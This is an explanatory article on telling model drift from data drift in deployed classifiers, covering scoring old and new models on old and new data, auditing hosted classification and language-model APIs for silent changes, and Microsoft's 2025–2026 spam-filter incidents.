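# Model drift and data drift in deployed classifiers: how to tell them apart and how to respond

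## What can change in a deployed classifier, and how to tell which change it was

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might mark an email as spam or not spam, or an X-ray as showing a collapsed lung or not. Developers collect examples, label each one with the correct answer, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's answers match the labels as well as possible. The result is the model. Developers then score it on labelled examples kept out of training. The most common score is accuracy, the share of inputs it puts in the right class.

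Deploying a model means installing it where it answers live requests, either in a cloud data centre or on an edge node, a less powerful computer close to the users or sensors, such as a box beside a traffic camera. Engineers speak of a cloud-edge continuum because a service can run at many points between the two and move from one to another. The model itself usually changes too. Its operator may retrain it from scratch on a newer collection of examples, or partially, by adjusting only some of the parameters or by continuing from the present ones with a few recent examples. Online retraining updates the model while the service keeps running.

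A classifier that worked in March and fails in June may have changed, or it may be receiving different inputs. Ordinary debugging is little help in deciding which, because no document lists what a trained model should do for each input. For that reason, Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) write in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, "there is no simple definition of a bug". They imagine a team that tests a network for recognising cats, expects an accuracy between 89% and 90%, and then measures 70% in use. That gap is evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the change.

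### Two definitions and their rivals

Model drift is a change in the classifier itself, while data drift is a change in the data the classifier receives in use, whether because time has passed, the operator has moved the service or a data source has changed. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) gives "online partial or full re-training" as an example of model drift and "service redeployment or migration in the cloud-edge continuum" as an example of data drift. The paper gives no formulas for either, because it uses the terms only to motivate a system in which several trained models can replace one another.

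Neither definition depends on accuracy. A retrained model has drifted even if it scores higher than its predecessor, and a harmless shift in the inputs is still data drift. From here on, "performance decay" means a fall in accuracy or any other measure of quality, whatever its cause.

Much of the field uses the words differently. Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024), in *What is model drift?*, an explainer for IBM, define model drift as the decline in performance itself, and list concept drift, data drift and changes in upstream data as its types. In that usage, a model can "drift" even though nobody has changed it. Santhanam and colleagues distinguish model drift from data drift as effect from cause, and hold that data drift is necessary but not sufficient for performance to drift. They point out that a cat recogniser trained on enough white and black cats may be unaffected by a change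 in their proportions. Their claim that data drift is necessary holds only while the model stays fixed, because retraining it on a bad batch of examples can lower accuracy even when the inputs have not changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the terms interchangeably in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring medical AI, which mentions changes "commonly referred to as data drift (or concept drift, or model drift)". The FDA's glossary defines data drift more narrowly, as a change over time in the distribution of inputs that a deployed model receives. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) limits data drift further, to changes in the inputs that leave the correct answer for each input the same, and criticizes other authors for using the terms interchangeably.

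A usage closer to the Milan group's comes from edge computing. In *Online Resource Allocation for Edge Intelligence with Colocated Model Retraining and Inference*, Cai, Zhou and Huang (2024) use "model drift" to mean any change in the distribution of a model's parameters after deployment. Their example is compression, which shrinks a model to fit a small machine. Compression also changes the classifier itself, without any retraining. According to *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), among 101 AI medical devices with a reported update, six had been retrained on new data, 13 had a changed model design, and 22 had a model change that the manufacturers did not specify.

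Because sources use the terms so loosely, a reader has to check what kind of change each one describes before comparing them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) concluded from workshops and a literature review at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a common terminology for monitoring is only beginning to develop.

### The forms of data drift

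Write X for an input, Y for its correct class, and P(X, Y) for the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of input and correct class occurs. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y) is how often each class occurs. P(Y | X) is the probability of each class for a given input, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) separates changes by which of these terms shifts.

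In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. A vehicle recogniser moved to another street camera receives more night scenes and odd angles, but the correct label for a picture of a bus is still "bus". The model may do worse because more of its inputs are now of kinds that were rare in its training data.

In label shift, P(Y) changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) adds the condition that P(X | Y) stays the same, with medicine in mind, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. P(Y | X) still changes. Suppose that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. When 10% of patients are ill, the probability that a coughing patient is ill is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When 30% are ill, it is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

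Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) that is not caused only by a change in class frequencies. The correct answer for some inputs is now different, so the model gets inputs wrong that it used to classify correctly. For example, a payment pattern that used to indicate an honest customer may now indicate fraud.

Other papers name these changes differently. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that most existing definitions apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, which would cover all three forms. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the term this way, calling a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift. This distinction matters in practice because an operator can detect virtual drift without labels but usually needs labels to detect real drift. Pham and colleagues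 report that some methods presented as concept drift detectors monitor only P(X), on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y | X) change together.

Data corruption is a fault in how the data pipeline records the features of a case. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses X for the true features, X* for the recorded features and P(X* | X) for the recording process. In covariate shift P(X) changes, whereas in corruption P(X* | X) changes and P(Y | X), the relation that the model should capture, stays the same.

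Their example is a music streaming service whose classifier predicts churn, meaning which subscribers will leave. One input is the user's recent activity. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them really are about to leave. Recorded activity also falls if a database join fails because identifiers no longer match and the pipeline fills the missing activity counts with zeros, but then nobody is more likely to cancel. The two events can look alike on a dashboard that plots the inputs. The fault can also look like concept drift, because many users with a recorded activity of zero are now loyal listeners, so the correct answer for that recorded input has changed.

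A unit error does similar damage. In an example from *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), an engineer switches to a better maps service that returns kilometres where the old one returned miles. IBM's explainer classifies such cases as model drift. But Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish corruption from drift because a model that adapts to corrupted inputs learns the fault, which they consider an error.

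### Scoring both models on both sets of data

When model and data have both changed, comparing last month's accuracy with this month's mixes the two effects. The remedy is to cross them. Keep the old model and the old test data, and score each model on each data set. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, scientists at the FDA, proposed this for medical devices whose makers update both the model and the test set. They write S(M | D) for the score of model M on data D and give names to three quantities:

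- learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)
- potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)
- retention = S(new model | old data)

With a longer history, retention is a weighted average over all the earlier data sets, with more weight on recent ones. The change in the headline score equals learning minus potential. Burgon and colleagues show why the headline score is not enough with two toy cases in which it rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In one case learning is zero and the score rises only because the new test set is easier, while in the other the whole gain comes from the model.

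Take a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 94% to 91% since its operator moved the service to another site and retrained the model there. The four scores are these:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 94% | 88% |
| New model | 90% | 91% |

The three-point fall in accuracy can be split in two ways. If we count the data change first (the top row), the old model drops from 94% to 88%, a loss of six points, and switching to the new model then raises accuracy to 91%, a gain of three. If we count the model change first, accuracy on the old data drops from 94% to 90%, a loss of four, and moving to the new data then adds one. Retraining raised accuracy by three points on the new data but lowered it by four on the old data, so its share of the fall depends on which change is counted first.

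Both splits are correct. The new model is three points better than its predecessor on the new data and four points worse on the old data, so its effect depends on the data. The seven-point difference between those two figures is an interaction, which can't be attributed to either change alone. The order would make no difference only if the interaction were zero.

A standard way to divide such a sum is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages each contribution over all possible orders. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use it in *Why did the Model Fail?* to study a fixed model whose performance changes because several distributions have shifted at once. There, too, each shift's share depends on the order in which the changes enter. Applying the rule here gives (−6 + 1) / 2 = −2.5 points for the data change and (+3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5 for the model change.

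That division is fair for a report on what went wrong, but it misleads as a guide to action. A negative share for the new model seems to be a reason for rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. Rollback would put the old model on the new data, where it scores 88%, three points lower than the new model. An operator choosing a model for the data now arriving needs only the right-hand column.

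If the old model had scored 93% on the new data instead of 88%, reported accuracy would still have fallen from 94% to 91%, and the new model would still score 90% on the old data. But the new data would be almost as easy for the old model as the old data, and retraining would have lowered accuracy on both. Counting the data change first attributes one point of the drop to the data and two to the new model, so rolling back would recover two of the three lost points.

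The left-hand column also matters when some of the incoming data are still of the old kind, as when a hospital network adds a site and keeps those it had. In a case study in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, retraining classifiers for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on data from other sites improved their performance at those sites but worsened it at the original training sites. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this risk, defined as the change in error on the old data when a new model replaces the old one. The bound has separate terms for data shift and model change. In the original table, with 88% in the upper right, the new model gains three points on new inputs and loses four on old ones. If a share w of the traffic is still of the old kind, the new model performs better overall when 3(1 − w) is greater than 4w, which means w must be below three sevenths,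 or about 43%.

Tracking the same scores over a series of updates shows where a model is failing. Burgon and colleagues simulated four successive updates of an X-ray classifier while the mix of patients changed gradually. When they froze all but the last layer, performance fell with each update. Learning stayed below potential each time while retention held steady, so the model had kept its accuracy on the old patients but failed to adapt to the new ones. In another run, which introduced two new populations in turn, the model scored highest at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the high score came from an easier test set.

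The table does not distinguish between the forms of data drift. Suppose that a failed join caused the 88%. The new model, retrained on corrupted records, handles them better than the old one and so looks like an improvement. Once an engineer repairs the join, the inputs look like the old data again, and the left-hand column applies, with 94% for the old model and 90% for the new. The right response is then to repair the join and roll back, even though the same four numbers were a reason not to roll back in the earlier case. Engineers can find out which case they have only by inspecting the pipeline.

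### What the test needs, and what happens without it

The comparison requires an archived copy of the old model, a stored set of labeled old data (a reference set), and labels for a sample of the new data. Each model also needs test examples it was not trained on, or its score will be too high.

Without the archived model, the operator still has the old score of 94% in a log and can measure the new model's 90% and 91%. These three numbers are the same in both versions of the example. The fourth number is 88% in one version and 93% in the other, and measuring it requires the old model. The operator therefore cannot know whether rollback would help and has no model to roll back to.

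A lack of old data is less serious for the immediate decision, because the right-hand column can still be filled in and used to choose between the two models. But the left-hand column cannot be filled in below the logged 94%, so there is no warning if the new model does worse on inputs of the old kind. Santhanam and colleagues explain that old data are often missing because the sets may be very large, access may be limited, or a licence may forbid any use after the training period.

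Labels for the new data are the most harmful thing to lack, because the whole right-hand column depends on them, and they are also what operators most often lack. The label delay, which is the time between a prediction and the discovery of the correct answer, can be long. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that is discovered through a later chargeback and loan defaults that happen months after the lending decision. Without labels, an operator can still test whether the inputs have changed, and can run both models on the new inputs to measure how often they disagree, which is called prediction churn. When two models agree on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so if they disagree on 2% of the inputs, replacing one with the other cannot change accuracy by more than two percentage points.

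The missing scores can be estimated from old labelled data, but the estimate is reliable only if the method suits the cause of the change. Leest and colleagues tested two methods on the churn classifier, measuring the error in the estimated F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found and runs from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs, and so assumes that the population has changed. Its error was 0.01 when listeners' behaviour had shifted and 0.16 when a join had failed for half the rows. Optimal transport matches new inputs to old examples and keeps the old labels, which suits a recording fault. Its error was 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 for the change in behaviour. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The operator therefore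 needs to know the cause before relying on either estimate, so the estimated scores can't be used to identify it.

Even a complete table can mislead if it is based on too few labels. If the new model is right and the old one wrong on 5% of the new inputs, and the reverse is true on 2%, the new model is ahead by three points, as in the example. With 1,000 labelled inputs, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points either way, which is small enough to act on the result. With 200, the margin is about 3.6 points, and the old model could still be the better one.

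### Why the response should depend on the cause

If only the model changed, the previous version is a known good state that can be restored without training or new labels. It worked on similar data, and its scores are on file. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described keeping old or simpler versions in reserve for this purpose, and one spoke of going back to a fallback model "until someone will fix the production model". Sadeghian and colleagues assume in their experiments that a rollback costs a fifth as much as a retraining run. They did not measure this ratio, but the reasoning is sound enough, since a rollback has the overhead of a release without the computation of retraining.

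If the data changed, rollback is hard to justify because no earlier version was fitted to the new data. The operator can instead retrain on the new data, which takes labels, computing power and time. Model substitution, which replaces the model in use with another already trained one, is faster but requires a pool containing a model that suits the new conditions. If the change was corruption, the right response is to repair the inputs, not to retrain. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* also distinguishes slow shifts in the distribution, which retraining can fix, from silent pipeline errors, which need an engineer at once. Where labels are too late or too few for any of these responses, the operator can leave the model in place and watch it more closely, which Sadeghian and colleagues call an alert.

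This argument can fail in real incidents. The two causes often occur together, because operators usually respond to data drift by retraining, which is itself model drift. An operator who retrains after a migration has changed both the data and the model, so if the result is poor, rollback may be right even though the data did change, as in the example with 93%. A migration can also sometimes be reversed, which brings back the old data and makes the old model the right one to run again. Some drift reverses on its own. Sadeghian and colleagues list recurrent drift among its forms, and seasonal buying is the standard example. A model from last winter may fit this winter better than any trained since, in which case the archive does hold a version fitted to the "new" data.

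## Commercial classification services that changed behind a fixed address

Model drift is easiest to recognise when the test data stay the same. A company that buys classification as a service sends each input to a vendor's web address, known as an API or endpoint, and gets back a class and often a confidence score, but never sees the model. If the company sends the same inputs a year later and gets different answers, the data haven't changed, so the vendor must have changed the classifier or the software that runs it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) call this an "API shift" in *Did the Model Change?* and distinguish it from shifts in the data.

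### What tests between 2020 and 2022 found

Chen and colleagues ran 12 public labelled datasets, four each for sentiment in reviews, emotion in faces and spoken words, through three vendors' services in April 2020 and again in April 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of the 36 pairs of service and dataset. Most of these changes were between 1% and 3%, but Google's accuracy on DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, changed by more than 20%. IBM's accuracy on another set of spoken digits fell by 7%, partly because the newer version of its speech service labelled more recordings of "four" as "five".

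The same update could help one customer and hurt another. Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on Yelp reviews and two sets of Chinese reviews, but less accurate on IMDB film reviews. A customer can therefore learn little about accuracy on its own inputs from a vendor's assurance that a new version is better on average.

The group continued testing for another year and added harder tasks, such as reading text in photographs. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) published 1.76 million recorded predictions from 2020 to 2022 in *HAPI* and found performance shifts in more than 60% of 63 pairs of service and dataset. They also measured prediction churn, the share of answers that changed. Amazon's sentiment service changed its answers on about 10% of the 25,000 IMDB reviews, while its accuracy moved by only about 1 percentage point. With two classes, every changed answer either corrects a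 mistake or makes one, so about 1,375 changes went in one direction and 1,125 in the other. A customer who watched only accuracy would have seen the net difference of about 250 reviews.

Confidence scores also changed, and not always in the same direction as accuracy. Between 2020 and 2021 the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service on DIGIT rose by 31.7% on recordings where its answer stayed the same, yet its accuracy fell by 1.5%. A customer who accepts any answer with a score above 90% and sends the rest to a person would now accept more wrong answers without review. Prices did not reflect these changes. Google charged $60 per 10,000 speech queries in all three years, and most other prices barely changed.

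These figures describe the services as they were from 2020 to 2022, and the vendors may have changed them since. The figures also compare old and new models only on old data, which is half of the four-way comparison.

### Measuring the change with few paid queries

Accuracy does not show which classes an update has made harder. A confusion matrix does, by giving the share of all inputs that falls into each combination of true class and predicted class. Take a service that sorts reviews into positive and negative, tested on a dataset with equal numbers of both:

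| True class | Old model: positive | Old model: negative | New model: positive | New model: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45% | 5% | 44% | 6% |
| Negative | 12% | 38% | 9% | 41% |

Accuracy, the sum of the correct cells, rose from 83% to 85%. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one shows that the share of reviews that are negative but labeled positive fell by three points, while the share that are positive but labeled negative rose by one. This helps a company that uses the service to find complaints, because the service now misses fewer of them.

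The customer has the old matrix on file, but measuring the new one with random queries can take nearly 20,000 paid calls. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm, MASA, that spends the calls where the service's answers are least predictable. It needs a labelled dataset and works like this:

1. Split the dataset by true class and by difficulty. A cheap model can supply the difficulty through its own confidence. In the example this gives four groups, each a quarter of the reviews: easy positive, hard positive, easy negative and hard negative.
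2. Send two random reviews from each group to the service.
3. Estimate each group's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the predicted classes. It is 0 if the service always gives the same answer and 0.5 if it splits evenly between two.
4. Score each group as (p / n) · (σ + bonus), where p is the group's share of the dataset, n the number of queries it has had and σ the square root of its uncertainty. Send one random review from the group with the highest score, update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out. The bonus shrinks as n grows, and it keeps the algorithm from neglecting a group whose first few answers happened to agree.
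5. Multiply the shares of answers in each group by the group's share of the dataset, add up the groups with the same true class, and subtract the old matrix.

Suppose the updated service gets 4% of each easy group wrong, 20% of the hard positives and 32% of the hard negatives. The best split of 1,000 queries is then about 156 for each easy group, 318 for the hard positives and 371 for the hard negatives. Negative reviews labelled positive make up 0.25 × 4% + 0.25 × 32% = 9% of the dataset, three points below the old 12%. Splitting the queries equally would take about 15% more of them to reach the same sampling error. This modest gain grows when a service is almost perfect on most groups and unreliable on a few.

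The savings on the 12 real shifts were larger. Chen and colleagues aimed to keep the error for the whole matrix (the square root of the summed squared errors of its cells) within 1%, with 95% probability. For Google's service on one set of spoken digits, MASA needed 1,100 queries and random sampling needed 18,500, which at Google's price is $7 instead of $111. For Amazon's service on IMDB, MASA needed 10,300 queries instead of 20,800. But Amazon charged $0.75 per 10,000 queries, so random sampling would have cost under $2, and MASA is worth using mainly for expensive services.

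A confusion matrix also hides changes that cancel out. If an update corrects the labels of 1,000 negative reviews and mislabels 1,000 other negative reviews that had been labeled correctly, every cell stays the same. To see such a change, a customer has to store the service's answer to each input and compare it with the answer after the update.

### Detecting changes in hosted language models

A customer can now get a classifier without a specialised service by sending text to a hosted language model with an instruction to answer with one of a few labels. The vendor can change such a classifier by, for example, training the model further, storing its parameters at lower precision to save money (quantization), or rewriting the hidden instructions that precede each request.

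*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two samples of answers to the same prompts. One sample comes from the endpoint today, and the other comes from either the same endpoint at an earlier date or a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If answers agree more within each sample than between the samples, the two sources differ. When the answer is a single label, the test amounts to comparing how often each label appears for each prompt.

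With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against deliberate changes such as quantization. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those produced with the parameters Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. A mismatch does not prove harm, because on a set of programming tasks the measured distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

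An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive if it runs every hour. Some endpoints return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record up to 20 log probabilities. These values fluctuate between identical requests, so they average them over repeated requests and measure the difference between two periods. They then shuffle the requests between the periods many times and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

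They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
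| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Over more than four months in 2025, the group monitored 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 400 false alarms a year on each endpoint. To avoid this, they reported a change only when the score was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No vendor confirmed a change. Of the vendors they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

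The test can detect a single step of further training, which may not alter any label a customer cares about, and it can't show what changed. It is best used as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller check. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from a model's answers alone. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so that the model should always return its most likely token. For most inputs one token is far more likely than the others, so a small change to the model doesn't alter the answer. For a few inputs two tokens are almost tied, and the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a tiny change in the parameters breaks the tie, and the model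 then always gives the same answer. The researchers look for these "border inputs" by sending random short prompts three times each. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compare three new answers per input with that record.

This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 for about the same money. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who had built a classifier on the first model and missed the notice would have unknowingly been using the second at the same address.

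A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to catch. If a tenth of the traffic goes to a model that is ten points less accurate, overall accuracy falls by one point, too little to detect reliably with a few hundred labelled inputs. Honest hosts also differ in temperature and default instructions, so a sensitive test may wrongly flag them. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb the host's settings, and counts the answers that still stand out. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, which cost under $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up it never detected it, even with 400 requests. Model Equality Testing and a later method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs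 with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) could not detect 10% substitution once the testers had calibrated them to tolerate honest variation. The *API-TAIL* method needs a local copy of the model, so customers cannot use it on GPT or Claude.

Vendors can also restrict or remove the settings that these tests rely on. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to reject requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from its API version of 21 October 2026, so nobody can run the border-input test at temperature zero on that version.

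### What a customer can do without access to the model

Many vendors offer a dated version of a model alongside a name that points to the latest one. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags text and images for categories such as hate and violence, is available as omni-moderation-latest, but OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also lists a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Using the dated name, known as pinning, should protect customers from unannounced updates, and the log-probability results suggest that OpenAI's endpoints did stay stable in 2025. However, pinning does not protect against problems in the infrastructure that runs the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks without detection, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

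Pinned model versions also expire. OpenAI's deprecation list gives shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and every request to a retired model returns an error. Its Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, lasted exactly a year. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how applications cope with shutdowns, cites trackers' estimates that a hosted model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

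Some customers have fine-tuned a hosted model by training it further on their own labelled examples. When OpenAI retires a base model, its fine-tuned versions also become unavailable, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-service platform. After that, customers who lose a fine-tuned classifier will have to rebuild it another way.

With pinning, the customer therefore knows the date of a change that would otherwise be unannounced, and can use the notice period to compare the old and new models. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both before switching. If labels take longer to arrive than the notice period lasts, the customer has to compare the models on inputs it has already labelled.

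A hosted classifier can change while its address stays the same, which is one reason to keep a reference set and run it on a schedule. Researchers who used Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, learned this late. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service in February 2023 to rescore about 99,000 text prompts that others had scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models from a public benchmark that was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and one moved from 35th place to 23rd. The service's maintainers had warned that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark operators to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and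 to rescore everything if the control set's results have changed.

A reference set can reveal a change before anyone labels the inputs. If an update alters 1% of the answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 stored inputs will get a different answer. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the customer should first run the set twice on the same day and use that disagreement as a baseline. Borderline inputs are the most sensitive to a change, but they belong in a separate list because they would make the measured accuracy too low. The customer then needs labels to decide whether the change did any harm.

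If the scores have moved but the answers are still good, a new threshold may be enough. For example, if an update lowers every score by 0.1 without changing the order of the inputs, a customer who acted on scores above 0.9 can act on scores above 0.8 and make the same decisions as before. If the order has changed, no threshold will reproduce the old decisions, and the customer should use the reference set to choose one that gives an acceptable error rate. In the Perspective data, 232 prompts rose above the usual cut-off of 0.5 while about 10,000 fell below it, so a lower cut-off would bring back many of the lost prompts but would still flag those 232. OpenAI deliberately changed the meaning of its scores when it introduced omni-moderation-latest, calibrating them to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation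 model*). Thresholds set for the older scores need checking after such a change.

The remaining choice is to move to another vendor, which amounts to model substitution by hand. HAPI lists three services for every task, and their prices vary widely. In 2022 Google charged $15 per 10,000 images for reading text in photographs, while the Chinese company Tencent charged $210. Old comparisons are unreliable because rival services drift too. Google's speech service was the least accurate of three on DIGIT in 2020, but its accuracy rose 20% the next year. Sometimes customers have to move because a service is closing. Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration.

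Customers cannot roll back a bad model update themselves, though rollback is the usual response, because the earlier version exists only on the vendor's machines. They have at most a log of its answers. Once the vendor withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can score it on new data or repeat an old test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of 15 hosted models tested in late May and early June 2026 were gone when researchers queried them again on 17 August. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point, but for now customers cannot call them. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

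Open-weight models are the exception. A customer who had downloaded the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model could have kept running it after Together AI's redirect, but would have had to supply the hardware.

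## Microsoft's spam filter in 2025: returning to the previous model

When a company rents a classifier, only the vendor can restore an earlier version. Microsoft did this in the spring of 2025 with the spam filter in Exchange Online, its hosted email service for organisations. The filter delivers each incoming message to the inbox, moves it to the Junk folder, or quarantines it until someone releases it. It uses a machine-learning model to detect spam and phishing, which is mail meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The model can mistakenly let spam through or block a legitimate message (a false positive).

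### Adobe links, then Gmail senders

On 22 April 2025, Exchange Online began raising alerts about links to Adobe's document service and marking legitimate email containing them as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that its model had flagged these messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Microsoft closed the incident, EX1061430, on 24 April. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft ran a procedure called Replay Time Travel on the affected links and changed the machine-learning logic to produce fewer false positives. The procedure's name suggests that it checks the links again. Microsoft did not mention returning to an earlier model.

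The false alarms also led to a data leak. Users of ANY.RUN, a service for analyzing suspicious files, checked links that Microsoft had wrongly flagged as malicious. As a result, the service received more than a thousand Adobe files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made those analyses private to stop the leak.

The next fault, EX1064599, affected mail from Gmail accounts, and Microsoft explained it in the same words. It began on 25 April at 09:24 UTC, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Administrators could work around it by writing rules that let Gmail messages through. On 1 May, about six days after the fault began, Microsoft announced that it had gone back to the previous version of the model and that its monitoring data confirmed the recovery. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) gives the same account of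 the return to the earlier model.

*Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (janakkhadka, 2025), a post on Microsoft's forum, described a Gmail message that reached one recipient but was quarantined for another. Microsoft may have been running two versions of the model at once, as companies do when they release an update in stages, or the two recipients may have had different settings. Another user replied that the filter was quarantining mail sent within their own organisation, so the fault may not have been limited to Gmail.

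### Similar faults in the same service

In December 2024, Exchange Online wrongly flagged outgoing mail as spam. Microsoft blamed a "recent change to our model", as quoted in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024), and disabled the change. This is the clearest case of model drift among these incidents because Microsoft identified its own update as the cause and the errors stopped when it reversed the update.

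In February 2026 the filter quarantined legitimate mail as phishing for more than seven days. In *EX1227432* (2026), an alert sent to administrators, Microsoft blamed an updated rule for detecting malicious web addresses. The rule was part of the classifier, so updating it was model drift even though nobody had retrained a model. The successive notices collected in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) show that Microsoft's explanation was vaguer at first. For two days it attributed the fault to "ever-evolving criteria" that it needed because spammers were getting better at avoiding detection, and only then did it name the updated rule. Its explanation of the Gmail fault was similarly vague, describing the kind of mistake the model made but not what had changed.

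The latest case was a mail delay on 4 September 2026. Microsoft found that an anti-spam model was causing the service to slow some senders' traffic, and it disabled the model. Some organisations still had delays, and about two hours later Microsoft traced these to a separate rule and disabled that too, according to IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026).

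| Fault | Cause that Microsoft gave | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing mail, December 2024 | Recent change to the model | Disabled the change | Start not published |
| Adobe links, April 2025 | Resemblance to spam | Rechecked links, changed the model's logic | 2 days |
| Gmail senders, April 2025 | Resemblance to spam | Restored the previous model | 6 days |
| Web addresses, February 2026 | Updated rule | Allowed the addresses, released the mail | 7.5 days |
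| Delayed mail, September 2026 | Anti-spam model and a rule | Disabled both | About 7 hours |

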